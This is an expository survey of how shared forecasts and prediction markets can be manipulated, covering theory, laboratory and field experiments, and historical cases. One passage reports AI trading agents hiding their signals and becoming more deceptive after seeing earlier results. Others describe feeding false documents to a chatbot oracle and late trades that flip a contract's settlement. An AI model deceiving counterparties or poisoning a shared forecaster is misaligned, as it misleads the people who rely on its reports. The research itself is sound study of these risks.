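In the salt market, the oracle could forecast the price for each possible level of total shipments. With a 0.7 chance of strong demand, the expected price is $36 if the two firms together ship 72,000 tonnes and $30 if they ship 78,000. Publishing these numbers would change how much the firms ship, but the numbers would remain correct. But if towns also reacted by stockpiling salt, the oracle would have to condition on that too. Total shipments and the price would also have to share no hidden cause, such as Birch's private news of strong demand.

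Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a forecaster may have no reason to report it. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules can't guarantee honesty here, for the same reason that a lone forecaster might mislead the hospital. The first of their two remedies is to pay the forecaster in proportion to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus an accuracy payment too small to outweigh the difference between any two actions. This requires a decision-maker who follows the forecast and whose goals the operator can measure. It doesn't suit rivals, because an oracle whose pay rose with Alder's revenue would have a reason to mislead Birch.

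The second remedy is to subtract the part of the loss that comes from the event's unpredictability and score only the squared error that remains. In the earlier table, the forecast of 1 would then have a loss of 0.04 and the honest forecast of 0.6 would have none. The operator can't observe the unpredictability directly, but it can estimate it without bias from repeated outcomes, provided there are at least two for each condition that occurs. This is feasible for a forecast that a hospital applies to hundreds of similar patients, but not for a forecast of next winter's salt price, which has only one outcome.

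### Many people acting on one forecast

How strongly people react to a public forecast depends partly on what they expect each other to do. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied people who want their actions to suit the facts but also to match the actions of others. In Morris and Shin's model, each person chooses

(1 − *r*) × (best estimate of the truth) + *r* × (best guess of what others will do),

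where *r* measures the desire to coordinate. Everyone sees the same public forecast, which has precision *a*, and each person also has a private signal with precision *b*. All the errors are independent.

Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public forecast a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*). In equilibrium, people give it a weight of

*a*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)).

If *a* and *b* are both 1 and *r* is 0.5, the weight on the forecast is 2/3 instead of 1/2. To see why, suppose everyone else gives the forecast a weight of 2/3 and their own signals a weight of 1/3. My best estimate of the truth is halfway between my signal and the forecast. The others have all seen the forecast but not my signal, so my best guess of their average action is 1/6 of my signal plus 5/6 of the forecast. Averaging the two gives 1/3 of my signal plus 2/3 of the forecast, so I do best by using the same weights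 as everyone else.

Undetected manipulation of the forecast therefore has more effect when people want to coordinate. If someone secretly raises the forecast by 3, everyone's action rises by 2, compared with 1.5 if they had no wish to coordinate. If *r* is 0.9, it rises by about 2.7. This happens even though everyone is rational and has a private signal as good as the forecast.

Alder and Birch are in the opposite position because they compete on quantity. Their *r* is −0.5, which reduces the weight they put on an equally precise public forecast to 0.4. If they competed on price, *r* would be positive and the weight would be higher. An attack on a shared forecast would therefore tend to move competitors' prices more than their quantities.

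Morris and Shin used the model to argue that better public information can be harmful. They assume that the benefits of coordination cancel out across society, so welfare depends only on how close people's actions are to the truth. Mishin's slides for a doctoral proposal explain that a more precise public forecast always helps if *a* is greater than (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)*b*. Below that level, people rely so heavily on the forecast that improving it slightly does harm. Suppose *r* is 0.75 and private signals have precision 1. With no public forecast, the mean squared error of people's actions is 1. A public forecast with precision 1/8 raises it to 1.33.

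But the harmful cases are unusual, and critics have argued that the model supports publication. The expression (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is never more than 1/8, so improving the forecast can do harm only if private signals are at least eight times as precise as the forecast. A public forecast as precise as people's own signals is also better than no forecast, however much they want to coordinate. With *r* at 0.5 and both precisions at 1, the forecast reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.56.

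In their reply, Morris and Shin dropped the assumption that all errors are independent. In their example, again with *r* at 0.5, a central bank shares a source of error with the public, and disclosure isn't guaranteed to help even if the shared error affects the bank less. They admitted that the realistic values were debatable. The reply seems relevant to AI forecasters, which often read the same news as their users and so are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

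### Several forecasters that learn from each other's effects

Rivals may also have their own forecasting models, which they retrain on data influenced by everyone's forecasts. Commuting times, for example, depend on the routes that several navigation apps recommend. Researchers call this multiplayer performative prediction and study whether the models stabilize with repeated retraining.

Even a single forecaster may never settle on a forecast. In the Covid-19 example, a model that learns only from the latest outcome would alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. If it instead forecasts the average of all past outcomes, its forecasts approach 0.5. Farina and Perdomo proved a general version of this result. A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If a learner uses such an algorithm and then picks at random among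 all the models it has used, this mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with time. The result requires no assumption about how people react, and it extends to several learners at once.

Stability in this sense is much weaker than being right. In the Covid-19 example, the forecast stays close to 0.5, but the government imposes distancing exactly when the forecast is slightly above 0.5. A user who knows this rule and sees the current forecast can predict the outcome with certainty, while everyone else thinks the chances are about even.

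*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, October 2026) gives a condition under which ordinary retraining reaches a single stable outcome. It describes the feedback between learners with a "reflexivity matrix". Each entry is the most that one learner's best model can change when another learner's model changes by one unit. The matrix's spectral radius is the long-run factor by which disturbances can grow in each round of retraining. If it is below 1, the learners converge to a unique stable outcome from any starting point, and their total excess loss stays bounded however long they continue.

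Suppose Alder's best model changes by 1.5 for each unit of change in Birch's, while Birch's changes by 0.5 for each unit of change in Alder's. A disturbance that makes a round trip between them shrinks to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original size. The spectral radius is the square root of 0.75, about 0.87, so the system is stable even though Alder's sensitivity is greater than 1. If Birch's sensitivity were 0.8, the disturbance would grow by 20% on each round trip and the spectral radius would be about 1.10. If only one firm responded to the other, the radius would be zero, however strong the response.

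Earlier conditions reduced all the feedback to a single number and were sometimes much stricter than the new one. For nine learners in a ring, each influencing only the next, one earlier condition guarantees stability only if each influence is below 1/3, while the new condition guarantees it for any influence below 1.

A stable system can still amplify the effect of false data. Suppose the firms' responses are linear and someone keeps feeding Alder's model false data that would raise its forecast by 1 if Birch didn't react. With sensitivities of 1.5 and 0.5, Alder's forecast eventually rises by 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. With sensitivities of 1.5 and 0.6, it rises by 10. The same false data therefore has the most effect in a stable system just below the threshold, where retraining still converges and nothing looks wrong.

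Behavior above the threshold is less clear. Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed systems above it in which no learning method can avoid losses that grow steadily for a time, because noise prevents the learners from quickly telling which of two distant equilibria is the right one. The losses persist even if the learners share all their observations. Other systems above the threshold may still be stable, since the matrix contains upper limits on the feedback and the actual feedback may be weaker.

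The stability guarantee also requires that each learner has a single, clearly best model for any given data, finds it exactly in every round, and faces feedback whose strength doesn't change over time. An operator could make a system more stable by penalising learners for moving far from a fixed reference model, although this would generally change the models they settle on. The operator would find it hard to know whether a real market needed such a penalty. Estimating the matrix requires knowing how Alder's best model would have changed if Birch had deployed a different one, and the two firms' models may move together only because both saw the same cold winter.

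## Laboratory experiments with manipulators and shared advice

Real manipulators hide what they do, so outsiders rarely know who tried to move a forecast or what it would have been otherwise. Researchers know both in a laboratory, because they can choose the right answer, hand out the private signals, give some participants an outside stake, and run the same market without that stake.

The experiments give up a good deal of realism for this. In the market experiments below, participants typically earned $20 to $35 for a session, traded for two or three minutes at a time, and bet on a colour or letter that a computer had picked. They couldn't check a weather report or phone a county official, and they had no reputation to lose. These markets also had no AI forecaster. The market price took the place of the shared oracle, with traders supplying its information and observers relying on it.

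### Manipulators who bear their own trading losses

Hanson, Oprea and Porter ran an early experiment of this kind in 2006. An asset would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew another, so together they knew what it would pay. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. According to Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, the manipulation was ineffective because the other traders knew which way the manipulators wanted to push the price and allowed for it. Hanson and Oprea later built this kind of correction into their theory that manipulators can improve accuracy.

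In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008) studied people who watch a market without trading in it. Each market had eight traders and five observers. The traders traded a ticket that would pay either 0 or 100, and each received a clue to its value that was right two times in three. The observers had no clues, but they saw every bid, ask and trade as it happened and won a prize if they guessed the ticket's value.

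In some sessions, four of the eight traders were manipulators. They shared a target, 0 or 100, and each earned an extra 40 units of experimental money for every observer who guessed it. They also kept their ordinary trading profits and losses, so each had a reason to let the other three pay to move the price.

The manipulators raised the average price by 7 points when the target was 100 and had no effect on it when the target was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. However, the target was the true value in half the rounds, so successful manipulation would have led observers towards the truth as often as away from it, and their average accuracy could have stayed the same.

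A follow-up study, *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, had less reassuring results. After trading had ended, Tila and Porter showed new observers charts of prices from the same markets. They then compared both sets of observers with someone who had seen all eight clues. The table gives their estimates of how often the observers' guesses agreed with that person's when six of the eight clues pointed the same way.

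| What observers saw | No manipulators | Manipulators |
|---|---|---|
| Every bid, ask and trade, live | 74% | 68% |
| A chart of past prices | 69% | 53% |

Observers who saw only the chart did no better than chance when manipulators were in the market. Groups of three who decided together did no better either. The smaller drop among live observers is also statistically significant (p = 0.006). This is hard to reconcile with the original finding of no harm, although both studies had only three sessions per condition.

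Like the people with the chart, most users of a shared oracle would see a probability, and perhaps its history, but not the reports that had moved it.

### A manipulator with nothing to lose

Deck and colleagues kept the eight traders and the two-in-three clues but gave the manipulator strong advantages. Only one manipulator was active at a time, and that person knew the true value and held a third of the money in the market. Manipulators earned nothing from trading and were paid only according to how much the observers bet on the wrong outcome. They received $6.25 for a round in which observers bet half their budgets on it and $12.50 for a round in which observers bet everything on it. Four people, chosen from the better traders in earlier sessions, took turns in this role. A manipulator was active in 16 of the 20 rounds, and the other participants knew only that one might be present.

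The correlation between the average price and the price that all eight clues together would justify was 0.69 without manipulators and 0.02 with them. Extra money in the market doesn't explain the drop, because the correlation was still 0.59 in a session where honest traders had 50% more cash.

The observers' bets were also less accurate in the manipulated session. Each round, observers divided a budget between the two outcomes under a proper scoring rule, so their bets showed how confident they were. In the sessions without manipulators, the correlation between these bets and the price justified by the clues was 0.45 with the usual amount of cash and 0.64 with more. In the manipulated session, it was about zero for observers with experience of earlier sessions and −0.51 for newcomers, who would have done better by betting the other way.

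The balance of bids and asks still reflected what honest traders knew, because the manipulators placed only 22% of these offers. They took part in 57% of trades, but often by accepting other people's offers. Asks outnumbered bids by an average of 4.00 when the ticket was worthless and by 1.88 when it was worth 100. The observers who earned the most followed this balance, while those who earned the least followed prices. An oracle's operator has a similar advantage over its users because it can see the individual reports behind a forecast.

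These manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of their active rounds, although economists often expect trading losses to discourage manipulation. Knowing the true value presumably helped them. The honest traders lost an average of 9% of their starting money in those rounds.

Several differences could explain why manipulation destroyed accuracy here and did little in the two earlier experiments:

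- The earlier manipulators paid for their trading losses, while these had no reason to care about them.
- The 2006 traders knew the direction of the bias. Here they knew neither the direction nor whether a manipulator was active.
- Oprea and colleagues' manipulators shared the cost of moving the price and often had the truth as their target, whereas a single manipulator here always wanted observers to be wrong.

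Deck and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their experiment can't show which mattered most. They also ran only one session per condition. The same eight people traded throughout the session with manipulators, so an unusually gullible group could have produced much of the effect.

Their manipulator may still resemble a user of a shared oracle more closely than the earlier ones do. Uploading a false document to a chatbot costs almost nothing, and an operator that doesn't pay users for accuracy can't withhold payment from those who mislead it. Unlike the other traders in this experiment, a chatbot's other users can't profit by correcting its forecast.

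### Suspicion can do damage by itself

If people know that a forecast may be corrupt, they can discount it. *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021) tested how well they do so in 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, each with eight student traders and four student "managers". One of three states was true. Half the traders could rule out one of the false states, and the other half could rule out the other. The traders traded three contracts, one for each state. The managers then saw all the transaction prices and voted on a policy.

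Each manager gained 400 units (£4) if the chosen policy matched the true state and lost 400 if it matched a false one. Keeping the status quo paid 100. A manager who thinks a policy is right with probability *p* expects to earn 400*p* − 400(1 − *p*) from it, which exceeds 100 only if *p* is above 0.625. Without the market, each state had a probability of 1/3, so the managers would have done best to keep the status quo.

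In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who gained 1,000 if the managers adopted one particular wrong policy and lost 400 if they adopted either of the other policies. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether the manipulators were active. In the rest, the other traders and the managers knew only that there was a 50% chance the manipulators were active.

| Condition | True state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price | Managers adopted the right policy |
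|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, and everyone knew | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No manipulators, but people suspected them | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Manipulators, and everyone knew | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Manipulators, but people only suspected them | 68% | 58% | 43% |

In the second row, prices were as reliable as in the first, but the managers were less willing to use them. A manager whose vote decided the policy would have earned an average of 374 by always following the highest price, while the managers' actual votes were worth 237. The evidence that suspicion caused the difference is moderately strong. The share of votes for the status quo rose from 2.4% to 13.1% (p = 0.045), and the share for the right policy fell from 87.5% to 71.4% (p = 0.065).

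When manipulators were active, the managers' votes were worth less on average than the 100 they could have had by ignoring the market. Between a fifth and a third of votes went to a policy other than the one with the highest price, even though the price was still worth following on average. The highest price identified the true state in 25 of the 28 markets where it was at least four times the next highest. But distrust was justified in five of the 14 sessions, where managers would have done better in the manipulated rounds by keeping the status quo than by following the price.

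The manipulators got the policy they wanted in only about a fifth of markets. Mostly they made it harder to tell the true state from the one they were promoting, as Choo and colleagues had predicted from a model of how traders learn from prices. The manipulators still earned an average of more than 600 units a round, compared with the 250 they would have earned if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

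A rival could exploit this without manipulating the oracle. If Alder persuaded Birch that someone had tampered with an accurate forecast, Birch might ignore the forecast or bet against it, while Alder would still benefit from it. People who distrust an accurate source may also turn to a worse one. Choo and colleagues describe an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu in which some participants had an incentive to mislead. Markets pooled information better than group discussions did, but participants trusted the discussions more.

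The managers could rely only on prices and their suspicions. A firm that used the same forecaster every season could compare that forecaster's past predictions with outcomes, which might restore trust in a good forecaster or expose a corrupt one. The students did get feedback after each round, but Choo and colleagues found no systematic effect of experience on how the students voted.

### Biased advice to competing firms

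In those experiments, the people reading the forecast weren't competing with each other. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) gave advice to competitors in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*. They recruited 129 people in the UK to act as firms in a Cournot market, playing in fixed groups of three for 25 rounds.

The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. If a firm's two rivals make *R* units between them, its most profitable output is (99 − *R*)/2. All three firms choose their most profitable output, given what the others make, only when each makes 24.75 units and earns about 613. If they acted together as a monopoly, each would make 16.50 units and earn about 817.

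After the first round, an algorithm recommended an output for each firm by applying this formula to what its rivals had just produced and adding a small random error. The groups differed in what they saw:

- In the private condition, each person saw their own recommendation.
- In the shared condition, all three people saw the average of the three recommendations.
- In the biased private condition, each person saw their own recommendation minus 8.25, which is the gap between the equilibrium and monopoly quantities.
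- The control groups received no advice.

Participants knew whether their advice was private or shared, but the researchers didn't tell them about the bias. The table shows approximate output and profit per firm in the last round, based on the researchers' fitted trends.

| Advice | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 435 |
| Shared | 27.5 | 448 |
| Private | 24.9 | 591 |
| Private and biased | 21.5 | 700 |

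The groups with biased advice ended 6.13 units below those with no advice and 5.93 below those with shared advice. Both differences are highly significant, but they overstate the effect of the bias because the groups with no advice or shared advice produced more than the equilibrium quantity. The fairest comparison is with unbiased private advice, which differed from the biased advice only by 8.25 units. Groups with biased advice ended 3.40 units below those with unbiased private advice (p = 0.042), and the profit difference of 109 could be chance (p = 0.086).

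The gap of 3.40 was smaller than the bias of 8.25 because the algorithm advised each firm to produce more when its rivals produced less. If all three firms had produced the monopoly quantity, it would have advised each of them to make (99 − 33)/2 − 8.25 = 24.75 units. The advice equals the firms' current output only when each makes 20.625 units. On average, the groups with biased advice ended close to that level.

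Individuals didn't necessarily follow the advice. In the biased condition, people's output typically differed from their advice by about 6.5 units throughout. Rebholz and colleagues also couldn't separate the influence of the advice from what people learned by watching their rivals. But people showed no sign of noticing the bias. They rated their trust in the algorithm at 3.23 out of 5, compared with 3.29 for unbiased private advice.

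The bias helped all three users at their customers' expense, as critics say RealPage's rent recommendations helped landlords. Alder would instead want its rivals to receive biased advice while it knows the advice is biased. If two firms each produced 21.5 units because of the advice, a third firm that knew this would earn about 742 by also producing 21.5, but 784 by producing 28. Nobody in the experiment had this opportunity, because everyone in a group received the same type of advice. Rebholz and colleagues recommend testing mixed groups next.

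They also had no budget for a condition with advice that was both shared and biased, so the experiment doesn't show whether private or shared advice produces more collusion. They cite a 2025 experiment by Hunold and Werner on price recommendations, which they take to show that shared advice biased towards the monopoly outcome can help sellers collude. Shared advice has an advantage in producing collusion because each seller knows what the others have been advised to do.

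That finding may not apply when people choose quantities, since in earlier experiments they colluded less when choosing quantities than when choosing prices. In Rebholz and colleagues' experiment, people also made poor use of unbiased shared advice. They overproduced, even though following the advice exactly would have earned them more than other groups would have earned by following unbiased private advice exactly. Perhaps people value advice more when they think it is meant for them, but the researchers didn't test this.

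The stakes were low. Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, and their profits earned them only tickets in a lottery for four £15 prizes. They also knew when the game would end and played it only once. Firms that expect to compete for years have more to gain from restraint and more time to discover that their advice is biased.

### AI agents as traders

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) replaced the human traders with language models. Three agents traded in each market under the logarithmic scoring rule described earlier, and their private signals together determined the answer. The contracts were separable in Ostrovsky's sense, so in theory the price should have approached the truth in every equilibrium.

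The first 1,772 markets, run in January 2026, used eight models of varying ability. The median final price of the winning contract was close to 1 in the two easiest types of market, but fell to 0.73 in a harder type and to an uninformative 0.5 in the hardest. The hardest type was based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people must work out a fact about themselves from how others act. It requires more than two steps of reasoning about what others know, and most human participants in related experiments also stop at about two.

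In April, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the three easier types of market but no better in the hardest. In the hardest type, they tended to leave the price near 0.5 where the weaker models had been confidently wrong. This is an improvement for someone relying on the forecast, who is less likely to mistake a price of 0.5 for knowledge.

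Some agents in the January markets were told to maximise their profit over all the rounds they would trade in, and others to consider only the current round. The strategic instructions did not make prices significantly less accurate. This could mean that the market withstood strategic behaviour, or that the agents were incapable of it.

Their messages suggest the latter. In some markets the agents could post public comments, and all the agents could write private notes to their future selves. Agents revealed more of their signals in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the game were about to end, even when the game would last nine rounds. They then became secretive again. An agent that was planning ahead would have waited until its own last trade, when it had nothing left to lose by being honest.

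The agents held information back. In 99% of markets, their public messages were on average much shorter than their private notes and differed from them in content. Instructions to think ahead strategically had no effect on this. Length is a crude measure of secrecy, though, because a trader may write a short comment just to be brief.

Galanis therefore also had an AI judge how much each public message revealed about the agent's signal. In a further 1,728 markets using the original models, agents became more deceptive by this measure after reading a summary of which factors had affected accuracy and profits in the earlier markets. The summary didn't make the prices more accurate.

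These agents could mislead each other to make trading profits, but none had an outside stake that rewarded them for what a rival or an observer then did. The closest test of price manipulation started some markets at 0.3 or 0.7 instead of 0.5. This made no detectable difference on average, but it mattered in the hardest type of market, where the agents were least able to work out the right price.

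## Field experiments and recorded attempts in real prediction markets

Traders in a real prediction market may have months to notice a distorted price, compared with a few minutes in a laboratory market, and some run programs that search for mispriced contracts. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz concluded in a 2004 review that attempts at manipulation had little visible effect on prices after a short transition. The largest field experiment since then, however, found price effects that lasted at least two months.

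### Random bets in 817 markets

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) ran an experiment in 817 markets on Manifold, a platform with about 10,000 active users. They randomly chose whether to bet each market's price up by 5 percentage points, bet it down by 5 or leave it alone. They then recorded the price every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days. Because the choice was random, a lasting price gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down must come from the bets.

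| Time since the bet | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 points | 100% |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

All the later gaps were statistically significant (p < 0.01), and prices recovered much less than Rasooly and Rozzi had expected. Forty-six of the markets had settled by day 60, so their prices no longer depended on bets. The gap in the other 771 was 5.9 points.

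These markets were very small. They had attracted 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any that would have cost more than $2 to move by 5 points. Users couldn't withdraw their winnings as cash, but they could donate them to charity at 100 units of Manifold's currency to the dollar. Manifold's prices were nonetheless well calibrated.

Anyone who reversed one of these pushes could expect to earn only a few cents. Manifold's users trade with an automated market maker, a program that holds reserves of *y* "yes" shares and *n* "no" shares. A yes share pays 1 unit if the event happens, and a no share pays 1 unit if it doesn't. In a market that opened at 50%, the price of a yes share is *n*/(*n* + *y*). When someone spends *x* units on yes shares, the program adds *x* shares to each reserve. It then gives the buyer enough yes shares to bring the product *y* × *n* back to its old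 value.

Suppose the reserves are 1,000 yes shares and 1,000 no shares, so the price of a yes share is 0.5. A manipulator who spends 105.5 units receives 201 yes shares, which leaves reserves of 904.5 yes shares and 1,105.5 no shares and raises the price to 0.55. If the true probability is 0.5, the manipulator's shares are worth 100.5 units on average, for an expected loss of 5 units, or five cents. A trader who moves the price back to 0.5 can expect to gain that amount.

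Besides small rewards, a push can also last because traders disagree about the probability and dislike risk, so each stakes only a limited amount on their own opinion. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated such traders. With 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 1, only 40% of a 5-point push ever disappeared, compared with 82% with 61 traders. The rest of the push lasted even though these traders learned nothing from the price. When the simulated traders instead moved their beliefs 60% of the way towards the price, only 26% of the push disappeared. The field data don't show how much of the lasting effect came from traders who treated the bets as information.

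Some real markets recovered faster than others. The table compares how much of the push to the price had disappeared after a week in markets with and without various features.

| Feature of the market | With it | Without it | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
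| At least the median number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

All five differences are in the direction the model predicts, but only the first is significant at the 5% level. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign these features at random, so the markets may have differed in other ways. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), only 37% of the push disappeared within a week.

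Traders might correct prices faster when real money is at stake. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this by repeating the experiment in 110 markets on Manifold, which briefly offered trading in a currency that users could redeem for dollars, minus a 5% fee. They pushed prices up by 4 points in half the markets and down by 4 in the other half, at an average cost of $15.72. The 8-point gap between the two groups fell to 5.9 points after one day and 4.6 after six. Prices recovered somewhat faster than in the main experiment, perhaps because these markets were more active. The recovery was similar in both experiments among markets that had traded in the previous 24 hours.

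Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, because they bet only once in each market and a real manipulator could bet again whenever the price recovered. They also suspect that in the largest markets, a price change of the same size would last longer, since other traders would need more money to undo it. Nobody has tested this, and it conflicts with their finding that prices recovered faster in markets with more traders.

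### Why earlier experiments found short-lived effects

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. He compared each horse he bet on with another that had started with similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds and drew slightly more money to the chosen horses, but the net effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, Camerer cancelled his bets after about 12 minutes, and the effect of the bets seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes.

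Camerer cancelled his bets, after which they could affect the odds only if other people had responded to them. Rasooly and Rozzi left their bets in place, so the price stayed distorted until someone spent money to correct it. Camerer's result therefore shows that bettors were not fooled on balance, but it doesn't show that they would have offset a bet that he left in place.

Bettors at a racetrack also have good reason to ignore an early bet. Winners share the pool of money, so a bet on a horse pays less if others later back the same horse. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) point out in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that someone with inside information would therefore wait until the last moment to avoid attracting imitators. A buyer in a prediction market locks in the price when buying and has no such reason to wait, so other traders may take even an early bet seriously.

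Rhode and Strumpf's own experiment was closer to the one on Manifold. During the 2000 US presidential campaign, one of them made 11 rounds of trades on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The trades came to $3,116, about 2% of all trading in these markets, and took place late in the evening, when other traders would find it hard to rule out fresh news as the cause. The trades raised the return on the targeted contracts by an average of 4% within half an hour. Half of this increase had disappeared after two hours and all of it within twelve.

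The Iowa Electronic Markets included two linked markets, one on which candidate would get the most votes and one on the candidates' vote shares. News about the campaign should move both. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one, the price in the other hardly changed, which suggests that other traders didn't mistake the trades for news. When they traded in both at once, as someone with real news would, the effect on prices lasted about a day. Trading in both may have made the manipulation more convincing, although the estimates are imprecise.

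The disagreement with Rasooly and Rozzi could be partly statistical, because prices change for many reasons and a small lasting effect is hard to detect with few trades. A week after the bets, the price gap between the Manifold markets that had been pushed up and those that had been pushed down had a standard error of about 0.45 points, based on 556 markets. With 11 equally volatile markets, it would have been about 3 points. Rhode and Strumpf's trades initially moved the price in the winner market by only about 2.5 cents. But their average effect returned to zero rather than just becoming hard to detect, so there was probably a real difference as well.

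A likely explanation for that difference is that Iowa had about a thousand active traders, who could also follow the polls. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who started with the same opinion undid 52% of a push, while those who disagreed undid 40%. The size of the push can't explain the difference, since the Iowa trades moved prices by less than the Manifold bets did. Nor can the time left before settlement, because the Iowa trades began 110 days before the election. Time matters more at the racetrack, where a race settles the question within minutes.

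### Suspected manipulation without a comparison

Most recorded attempts were not experiments, so nobody knows what the price would have been without them. If the price returns to its old level, the manipulation may have failed, or later news may have pushed the price back. If it stays at the new level, other traders may have been fooled, or the supposed manipulator may have been right.

New York's election betting markets provide the longest record. They operated openly from 1880 to 1944, though their legality was often unclear, and newspapers quoted their odds almost daily before elections. Party operatives placed large bets, and their opponents often accused them of trying to influence voters. In 1916, people bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Democrats complained that year that Republicans were sending money to Wall Street to lengthen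 the odds against Woodrow Wilson and so discourage farmers in upstate New York from voting for him.

Rhode and Strumpf found 46 accusations of manipulation in newspapers. In 19 cases, someone was accused of betting to move the odds. The other 27 concerned fake bets between confederates or offers that the bettor withdrew when someone accepted, and these had little or no effect on prices. In presidential races, accusations of pro-Democratic betting coincided with a rise of about 12 points in the Democrat's price, most of which disappeared on the second day. When state and city races were included, the price was still somewhat raised after five days.

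The accusations show that people suspected manipulation, but not that it happened. They may also make its effects seem briefer than they were, because a journalist would be most likely to suspect manipulation after a sudden, unexplained jump in the odds, and some of these jumps reverse whatever their cause.

More recent markets record every trade. On 15 October 2004, the price of a George W. Bush victory on the exchange TradeSports fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes. The exchange confirmed that a single investor's trades caused the fall. The price recovered within minutes, and the investor would have lost more than 10% by buying the contracts back immediately. Traders probably found it easy to dismiss such a large fall with no news to explain it. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that very large pushes may be less persuasive than moderate ones for this reason, though they tested only moderate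 ones.

The investor's purpose is unknown. If it was to attract attention, the attack arguably succeeded, because it involved about $20,000 and received coverage in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

*Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses records of every trade in the 2012 presidential election market on Intrade, then the largest exchange for bets on that race. One account placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks and lost nearly $7 million over the campaign. On Election Day, it kept large standing orders to buy Romney contracts at around 30 cents per dollar of payout and to sell Barack Obama contracts at around 70 cents. Other traders had to fill all of these orders before they could move the price past those levels.

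Intrade's prices can be compared with those on Betfair, an exchange that offered almost identical contracts. As results came in, Obama's price rose on Betfair but barely moved on Intrade, where the trader spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold it down. When the trader withdrew at about 9pm, Intrade's price quickly jumped to Betfair's level. This is strong evidence that the trader distorted the price for several hours. Obama's contract had also been 5 to 10 points cheaper on Intrade for months. The trader may not have caused all of that gap, because high costs made it hard to profit from the difference.

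The motive is less certain. Rothschild and Sethi think the trader may have wanted to keep up donations, morale and turnout by making Romney look competitive. They doubt that any such plan succeeded, because many people had noticed that Romney contracts were cheaper on Betfair. They also can't rule out that the trader simply thought Romney was undervalued and found Betfair too inconvenient. The trader wasn't exploiting the price difference, since the trader bought on the more expensive exchange. Hedging against a rise in the stock market also seems unlikely, because share prices didn't respond to the campaign in the way such a hedge would require.

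The evidence from other elections is weaker. Researchers reported signs of manipulation in two markets on the 1999 Berlin state elections, but they had no comparison to show how far prices would otherwise have moved. In 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that $30 million in bets on Donald Trump had moved prices on Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based prediction market. Someone trying to create an impression of momentum could have placed these bets, but so could someone who expected Trump to win. We can't tell which from his victory, because a manipulator can back the eventual winner.

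### Changing the outcome to win the bet

A trader may find it easier to change what a contract settles on than what people believe. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start.

Suppose a trader holds 20,000 of these contracts, and Bitcoin is slightly below its starting price with seconds to go. The trader buys $1 million of Bitcoin, which lifts the price just enough, and sells it a minute later. If the trader pays on average 0.05% more than they get back, the two trades cost $500 plus fees and bring in $20,000.

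Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract launched on 12 February 2026. Polymarket settled the contract using an average of prices from several exchanges, which Binance's price followed closely. After the launch, net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. A small push to the price is most likely to decide the outcome when the contract is priced near even just before the end. In those periods, 6% of the total, the increase was 3.9 times as large as in the others.

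Within the next ten seconds, the price tended to reverse about a quarter of its last move in the near-even periods and about a tenth in the others. If the late trades had reflected news about Bitcoin, the price should have stayed where they had moved it.

Dai and colleagues then looked at the tenth of periods with the most unusual late trading. A side with a 90% to 100% chance of winning just before the end lost only 1% of the time in ordinary periods, but 34% of the time when the unusual late trading ran against it. This shows how much large late trades could affect results, but it is weak evidence about motive, because any such trade, whatever its purpose, would move the price and sometimes reverse the result.

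Some of these trades could have been hedges. A dealer who has sold contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises might buy Bitcoin to limit its losses. Dai and colleagues reply that such a dealer would usually trade gradually and would have almost nothing left to hedge once the outcome was nearly certain. But the trades came in a burst at the end, even in periods when the outcome had seemed almost decided.

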